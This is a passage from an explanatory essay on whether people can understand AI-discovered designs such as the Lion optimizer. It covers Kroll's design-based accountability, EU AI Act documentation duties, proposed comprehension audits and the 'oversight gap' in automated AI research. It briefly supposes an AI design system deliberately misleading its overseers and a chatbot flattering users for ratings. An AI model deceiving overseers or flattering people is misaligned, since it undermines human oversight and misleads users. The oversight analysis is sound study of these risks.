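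But to choose new tests, people need to know which ones the search has already used, and they may also need to know what its users learned during the search. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to specify at the start. Someone who receives only the finished program would not know which constraints were discovered late, or how earlier programs had violated them.

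So for designs with partial checks, the reply goes too far in dismissing the search, though it is right that nobody has to explain why each candidate won. A record of the evaluator, the tests and the number of candidates is enough to interpret the scores, and keeping one is much easier than explaining the search.

### Theory that came after the discovery

When Chen and colleagues published Lion, they tentatively suggested that it worked well because taking signs adds noise to the steps, which might help a network do well on new data. As evidence, they noted that ViT-B/16 made more errors on its training images when trained with Lion than with AdamW, but was 2% more accurate on other images.

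Later work found something more precise in the rule. With each step, Lion replaces w with (1 − ηλ)w plus or minus η. If w was between −1/λ and 1/λ, the new weight's distance from zero is at most

(1 − ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ

so no weight can ever leave that range. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that Lion heads towards a point where, roughly speaking, no small change within the range would lower the loss. Weight decay normally just pulls weights towards zero, but in Lion λ also sets a hard limit. The recommended λ = 10 for one image classifier keeps every weight between −0.1 and 0.1. An engineer who wants to reuse that setting on a network with larger weights should know this.

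The theory has since been useful beyond Lion. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) studies a family of optimizers that replace Lion's sign operation with other operations. The loss can rise with these optimizers, which makes it hard to see that they work. The paper constructs a related quantity that always falls when the steps are very small, and applies the analysis to Muon, which people designed. Muon limits how much a layer can stretch its input, much as Lion limits the size of individual weights.

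This is good evidence that people can come to understand a design after it is discovered, without relying on the search's history. But that understanding took a year or more, and it came because Lion was short, successful and public enough to attract theorists. A company's private training recipe that is replaced after a month would probably not get such attention.

The theory also doesn't yet explain why Lion often beats AdamW. It shows that Lion converges at the same rate as SGD, the simplest optimizer, counted in steps. But Chen and colleagues found SGD worse than AdamW on nearly everything they tried, so a guarantee that Lion shares with SGD can't explain Lion's advantage. The limit on the weights doesn't explain it either, at least for their largest language model. With λ = 0.01, the limit was 100, but the model trained for about 100,000 steps of at most 0.0001 each, so no weight could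 have moved by more than about 10.

### When the reply succeeds

The argument fully succeeds for a design with a complete check, as long as the check covers the claim people rely on. The matrix method would still be correct if it were hundreds of lines long and came from a search that nobody recorded.

For other designs, the argument depends on three conditions. Someone must have worked through the design, including its constants and any parts that do nothing, which is realistic for Lion's three lines but less so for 13 interacting settings. People must also be able to check the design with tests that the search did not use, under conditions close to those of its intended use. The consequences of a mistake must also be tolerable. Google's scheduling rule seems to meet all three conditions. The company describes it as simple, it has been tested in real use for more than a year, and engineers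 could presumably go back to the old rule if it failed.

Engineers could understand every line of a new optimizer for a company's largest training run and still have no test of it at that size, where a failure could waste weeks of computation on thousands of chips. They would have to judge from smaller runs whether the optimizer's advantage will hold at full size, and to do that they need to know which runs the search used to select it.

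## Whether understanding the design can make up for opaque weights

An engineer who knows why an optimizer works still can't read the weights it produces. If weights stay opaque, people who want to govern AI systems could concentrate on what they can understand: what a system is for, how its developers built it, and why they built it that way. EU law partly relies on this approach. But the approach assumes that somebody knows why the system was designed as it was, which may not be true when the design is automated.

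### Understanding a system through its purpose

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable. In his view, people who call a system a black box are looking at its mechanism when they should look at the people who chose to use it. The people who chose it decided that it was good enough for some purpose, so they must have had grounds for that decision, and others can ask what those grounds were.

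Kroll describes two ways to understand a system without following its inner workings. Intensional understanding comes from the design: what the designers wanted, how they tried to achieve it, and why they did it this way rather than another. Extensional understanding comes from measuring the system's inputs, outputs and effects. (The terms are from logic, where one can define a set by a rule, such as "even numbers between 1 and 9", or by listing 2, 4, 6 and 8.)

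One of his examples shows how much a single design requirement can reveal. COMPAS is a scoring tool that American courts use to estimate whether an arrested person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Kroll points out that this follows from the groups' different arrest rates, together with the requirement that a given score should mean the same risk for everyone. Some invented numbers show how:

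| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 300 | 300 |
| Later re-arrested | 150 | 100 |
| Rated high risk and re-arrested | 90 | 60 |
| Rated high risk but not re-arrested | 60 | 40 |
| Wrongly rated high risk, as a share of those not re-arrested | 60/150 = 40% | 40/200 = 20% |

In both groups, 60% of the people rated high risk are re-arrested, and the tool gives that rating to 60% of those who are re-arrested. But the error rate in the last row is still twice as high for the first group. Anyone who knows the requirement and the arrest rates can work this out without seeing the program.

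Kroll wants developers to disclose how they arrived at a design, including who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. This is close to asking why a search chose d* rather than d′. He says this information is always available, because "All software is designed and built by people". For ASI-Arch, that is only partly true. People can explain why they wanted linear attention and why they limited the training time, but not why the search kept one gate and discarded another.

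Kroll could reply that somebody still decided to adopt the result. He calls it malpractice to apply inadequate technology, and says a barrier to understanding is an illusion if people created it by applying learning methods to data without considering what the results should capture. We could then blame whoever adopted an unexplained design when it fails, but we still couldn't explain the design. A company that expected to be blamed might, however, test the design more carefully before using it.

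He also separates well-governed development from "unconstrained tinkering". An automated search can be either. If people wrote down the search space, the evaluator and the tests in advance, and reviewed them, the search is better governed than much human work, even if nobody can explain why the winning design did best.

### The reasons that EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some developers to document the reasons for their design choices. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must include "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". Developers must also record what the system optimises for, why their performance metrics are appropriate, and what they changed over the system's lifetime. According to INNOQ's *Annex IV*, a plain-language summary, providers must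 prepare this documentation before putting the systems on the market.

Annex XI sets similar requirements for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the documentation must again include the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, as well as the architecture, the number of parameters and the training methods. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office or to national authorities on request. Businesses that build on the model get separate information about its capabilities and limitations, so the design reasons may never reach an engineer who wants to adapt the model.

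It isn't obvious what a company should write about a design that came out of a search. For a learning-rate schedule, it might choose one of these entries:

1. "We chose this schedule because it scored highest."
2. "We tested 1,800 schedules on small models, retested the best five on new data, and assume that their ranking holds at full size."
3. A page by a language model on why the schedule works.

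The first entry is hardly a rationale. The second gives a reason to trust the search and states its most important assumption, but doesn't explain the shape of the schedule. The third looks most like what the law requires, but it could be entirely made up, since the wording about rationale and assumptions doesn't require the reason to have guided the choice or been tested. The second entry is probably the most useful to a regulator. There is little experience yet of what authorities will accept for high-risk systems because, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes, an amending regulation deferred the dates for those rules.

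Article 53 also exempts some open-source models from the documentation duty if their weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the law classes them as posing systemic risk. This is nearly the reverse of Kroll's view that disclosing a system's internals doesn't provide understanding and that the design process matters more. Under the exemption, a provider can publish the internals without keeping a record of the reasons for the design.

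### Examining the people instead of the documents

Accurate documentation doesn't guarantee that anyone at the company understands it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a research contribution, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. A contribution could be a new dataset, an experiment and its conclusions, or a change to a training recipe. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result has to answer for all of it, however much of it AI did.

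The auditors first study the code, results and decision records without telling the team. They then call a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, with too little notice for anyone to cram. The team may use AI tools to find and display its work but not to analyse it or compose answers. At least one person present has to know the answer to each important question. The auditors grade what people understood when they approved the work, so anyone who learned something afterwards has to say so.

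How much the team needs to understand depends on the subject:

| Required understanding | Subject |
|---|---|
| Deep | Architecture and design, the behaviour of the software, the process followed |
| Good familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internals, root causes of its behaviour |

If the team fails, it has to pause the work and any release that depends on it until it fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses permission to release anything, and the company has to withdraw affected releases. Individuals are not punished, partly to give them less reason to bluff.

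Bodkin and colleagues also allow for people leaving. They would give anyone extending a former colleague's work on an important system about two months to rebuild an understanding of it. Naur thought that nobody could revive a program's theory from documents alone, so he would probably have found this optimistic.

An optimizer found by search, such as the invented rule that divides each step by a + 0.02|m|, would be a difficult case for the auditors. The team could work out what happens when a rare token returns and look up which tests the search had used, but the auditors might ask why the rule beats Adam. The proposed grading standards require people to justify important design decisions and explain why their software works, but not to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour or understand deep learning better than the industry in general does.

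These standards conflict for an optimizer, because people choose one mainly for its effect on how models learn. Nobody can fully explain why Lion often beats AdamW, so the people who discovered Lion should presumably pass. A team that had never studied its new optimizer could also claim that nobody can explain it. Auditors could ask what the team had done to find out why it works, and fail the team if it had done nothing. The standard could also weaken over time, because if every company adopts designs that nobody can explain, the industry will understand less overall and auditors will be able to demand less.

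### Why 17 audits

If a quarter of a company's contributions would fail an audit, a randomly chosen one passes with probability 0.75. The probability that all of n random audits pass is 0.75ⁿ, so the probability of finding at least one failure is

1 − 0.75ⁿ

With 17 audits, the chance of catching at least one failure is 99.2%, while with 16 it is just under 99%. Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 a modest number for one quarter of the year. But if only 5% of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance of catching one, and reaching 99% takes 90.

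The calculation assumes that auditors choose at random and that failures are independent. Independence matters if auditors save time by examining several contributions from the same team. If a quarter of the teams understood none of their work and the rest understood all of it, auditors who spread 17 audits over only four teams would have about a 68% chance of finding a failure, because the other 13 audits would add no information.

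The auditors also have to recognise failures. If well-rehearsed answers fool them half the time, the rate of detected failures drops to 12.5%, and the chance of catching at least one in 17 falls to 90%. That is still high, but the audits would lead the company to underestimate how common the problem is.

Even when the method works as intended, 17 passes in a row do not rule out a small share of poorly understood work. That result would be very unlikely if a quarter of the contributions were poorly understood, but it would happen 42% of the time if one in 20 were. A poorly understood contribution could be the training recipe for the company's next model, so Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to choose some contributions for their importance or for signs that nobody had reviewed them.

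So far this is only a proposal. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. They concede that if the pilot found no gaps in understanding, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the audits were bad at detecting ignorance.

### The weights still determine the behaviour

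A team could pass every audit and still be surprised by its model. Write d for the design, including the training data, and s for the random seed. Training turns these into weights w, and the weights turn an input x into an output y:

w = T(d, s)

y = f(x, w)

Someone may know every reason behind d and still be unable to work out T or f without running them. Suppose a team trains the digit network twice, changing only the seed, and each version misreads 290 of 10,000 test pictures. They might share 200 of those errors, which leaves 90 pictures that only the first version misreads and 90 that only the second does. Both versions have the same design, so nobody could work out which pictures belong to which group from the reasons behind it.

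This is a serious objection to relying on design knowledge alone, but the design does rule some things out and make others more likely. The digit network can't answer with a letter. A model with linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size, so it has to lose some detail from a long enough text. If a company trains a chatbot to earn high ratings from users, one can expect it to flatter them, and can test for flattery before anyone complains. But one can't tell from the rating system how often the chatbot will flatter people or what will trigger the flattery.

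Kroll thinks measurement is necessary as well as knowledge of the design, partly because designers find it hard to foresee how a system will interact with the world. For example, the disparity in COMPAS followed from its requirements, but people noticed it because ProPublica measured it. Where knowing the design isn't enough, he recommends more testing.

Testing works better for a bank's loan model than for a general-purpose model. Most applications the loan model receives resemble earlier ones, and it has a clear job to be judged on. A general-purpose model has no single job, and people can type anything into it. Kroll's advice to check whether a system is fit for its purpose is therefore harder to follow for the models whose design AI companies are now automating.

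The tiers in a comprehension audit allow for this limit, since auditors can't demand an understanding of the weights that nobody has. Bodkin and colleagues describe their audits as "an early warning and a safety brake" and say that they don't make automated research safe. Understanding the design can guide the tests but not replace them. If the design is unexplained, testers have less guidance, and the weights are just as opaque.

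### Was human design any better?

Another objection is that there was never much design knowledge to lose, because human designers also rely heavily on trial and error. Kroll himself says that insufficiently documented development is remarkably common. If a person tried eight schedules and kept the best, nothing seems to be lost when an agent does the same.

The number of experiments can make a design process run by AI agents harder to understand than one run by people. Someone who tries eight training schedules in a week can probably remember each result, and may notice that every schedule with a fast start failed in the same way. If agents try 800, understanding every result at ten minutes each would take 133 hours, or more than three working weeks. People will read a summary instead, and whoever writes it will decide which patterns they see.

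How often the recipe changes also matters. A team that keeps a recipe for a year learns which settings are fragile, even if it chose the recipe by luck, but it has little time to learn this if agents replace the recipe every month.

The third difference is that companies reuse recipes. Suppose each recipe has a 5% chance of a hidden fault that harms every model trained with it. The chance that ten models are all faulty is about one in ten trillion if their recipes were designed independently, but 5% if they share one recipe. The average number of faulty models is 0.5 in both cases, but with a shared recipe either all ten are faulty or none are, so comparing the models won't expose the fault.

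People reuse human-designed recipes too, so reuse isn't peculiar to automated design. Reuse reduces the work of explaining each model, since a month spent studying one recipe benefits all ten models. This is perhaps the best economic argument for properly studying a recipe found by automated design, provided the company keeps it long enough.

### The oversight gap

The arguments from volume and speed concern a mismatch between the work that needs checking and the checking that people do. Chan and colleagues call this the oversight gap. They define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by finding errors in what AI systems produce. The gap is then

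oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Suppose 100 design changes a month need careful checking and people check 80, leaving 20 unchecked. If automation raises the number of changes to 300 and better tools allow people to check 240, they still check 80%, but 60 changes a month go unchecked.

Automation could also shrink the gap. Agents leave logs of nearly everything they do, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. Agents might eventually make fewer mistakes than people, and they give researchers time for oversight by taking over routine coding. Chan and colleagues compare this automation to high-level programming languages, which let people write more complex software that still does roughly what they intended.

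But researchers could spend the extra time making models more capable, and companies could employ fewer researchers. People who no longer do the detailed work may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors, which fits Shen and Tamkin's finding that programmers learned less about a new library when they had an AI assistant. A company with the staff and tools for good oversight can also decide not to pay for it. And if the system that suggests designs might deliberately mislead people, any record or explanation it writes is much weaker evidence.

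Chan and colleagues want companies to track the gap, for instance by comparing how often AI-written work turns out defective after different amounts of review. They also suggest recording how researchers spend their time, and which actions AI systems may take without approval. Bodkin and colleagues object that defect rates reveal a problem only after it has happened, and that nobody has said what value should make a company stop. They add that the companies' published figures, including those in Anthropic's automation index, don't measure whether staff understand the work.

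### Signs that people are reading less

Bodkin and colleagues looked for such evidence in public software projects from 224 organisations involved in AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the period from late 2025 to mid-2026. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the end. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

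Much of this fall may come from the growth in code alone. A contributor with 183% more code produces 2.83 times as much as before, so if reviewers write the same number of comments, the rate per line drops to 1/2.83, or 35%, of its earlier level. The match with 36% is partly luck, because one figure describes the median contributor and the other pools all the changes. Still, it suggests that reviewers may be doing about as much as they used to while the amount of code has grown. This supports the argument from volume better than it supports the idea that reviewers have become careless.

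The share of changes that get any human review is less alarming. It stayed at about 80% for changes without detectable AI use and was typically about eight points lower for changes with it. That difference disappears if every contributor counts equally, so a few heavy users may explain it. The clearest drop was among 42 accounts that use automation to submit very large numbers of changes. People reviewed about half of those accounts' changes in early 2024, but less than 30% by the end of the study. The later figure was about 40% among projects active throughout the study.

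These figures measure design knowledge only indirectly. A reviewer can approve a change without comment because she understands it perfectly, and a comment about a variable's name doesn't show that the reviewer understands why the design works. Open-source projects also differ from AI companies, which keep most of their important recipes secret.

Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that his colleagues are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of research done by models, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another copy has produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code about a model generation ago.

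Bodkin and colleagues chose these quotations to support their proposal, and two people can't speak for a company. Someone can also understand a design without reading its code, as the head of a large laboratory always had to. But by roon's account, people learn about the design from another model's summary, which they would also have to check. Participants at the 2025 Georgetown workshop also expected this trend. Toner and colleagues report that researchers already struggled to fully understand AI systems' outputs, and that more automation would probably mean fewer outputs that people can read and less time to review them.

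### Who made the choices for Atria Dawn

*Atria Dawn* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on who makes the decisions. It describes how 56 people built a language model for research and engineering with help from AI agents. The team collected records of 769 tasks to find out who had proposed each option and who had made the final choice. For methods and parameters, AI proposed 64.6% of the options, while people made 85.5% of the final choices and AI made 9.2%. People also made 93.4% of the final choices about goals.

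Over the same project, people gave agents more to do between instructions. The team followed 22 participants from 7 August to 4 September 2026, and the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5. The team concluded that people had kept their authority, but that each decision now depended on more agent work than one person could inspect closely. It worried that people might end up as reviewers who could only approve the work.

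Some of the records suggest that people still understood a good deal. Human help resolved 76% of the difficulties that participants recalled as the most serious in each task. In about a third of all the difficulties, people helped by diagnosing the problem or changing the method, and in another third they supplied missing context or a clearer requirement. Diagnosing a failed training run is hard without some idea of how it should behave. The team also noticed that what an agent learned from a failure stayed in that session or its records, and later tasks needed similar diagnoses again, whereas researchers remembered what they had learned. This counts against the view that human trial and error is no better than an agent's, since even people who began by guessing learned something.

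Less encouragingly, participants said that they couldn't have done their part of about a third of the completed tasks without AI, given the same resources. In some cases they probably just lacked the time, but in others they may have lacked the skill, which would also have made it hard to judge the AI's work. People still chose the final goal in 95.4% of these tasks, so choosing the goal evidently doesn't depend on being able to do the work.

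The counts of agent actions come from logs, but the other figures rely on participants' own reports. All of the figures concern a single project, and the paper also promotes the resulting model. The 85.5% does not measure understanding. If an agent proposes three training recipes with scores of 61, 63 and 66, and a researcher picks the third, that counts as a human choice. If she picked it only for its score, a line of code could have made the same choice, and the design process is as opaque as if the agent had chosen. Someone could estimate how often this happened by picking 20 of the recorded decisions at random and asking the people who made them why they rejected the other options.
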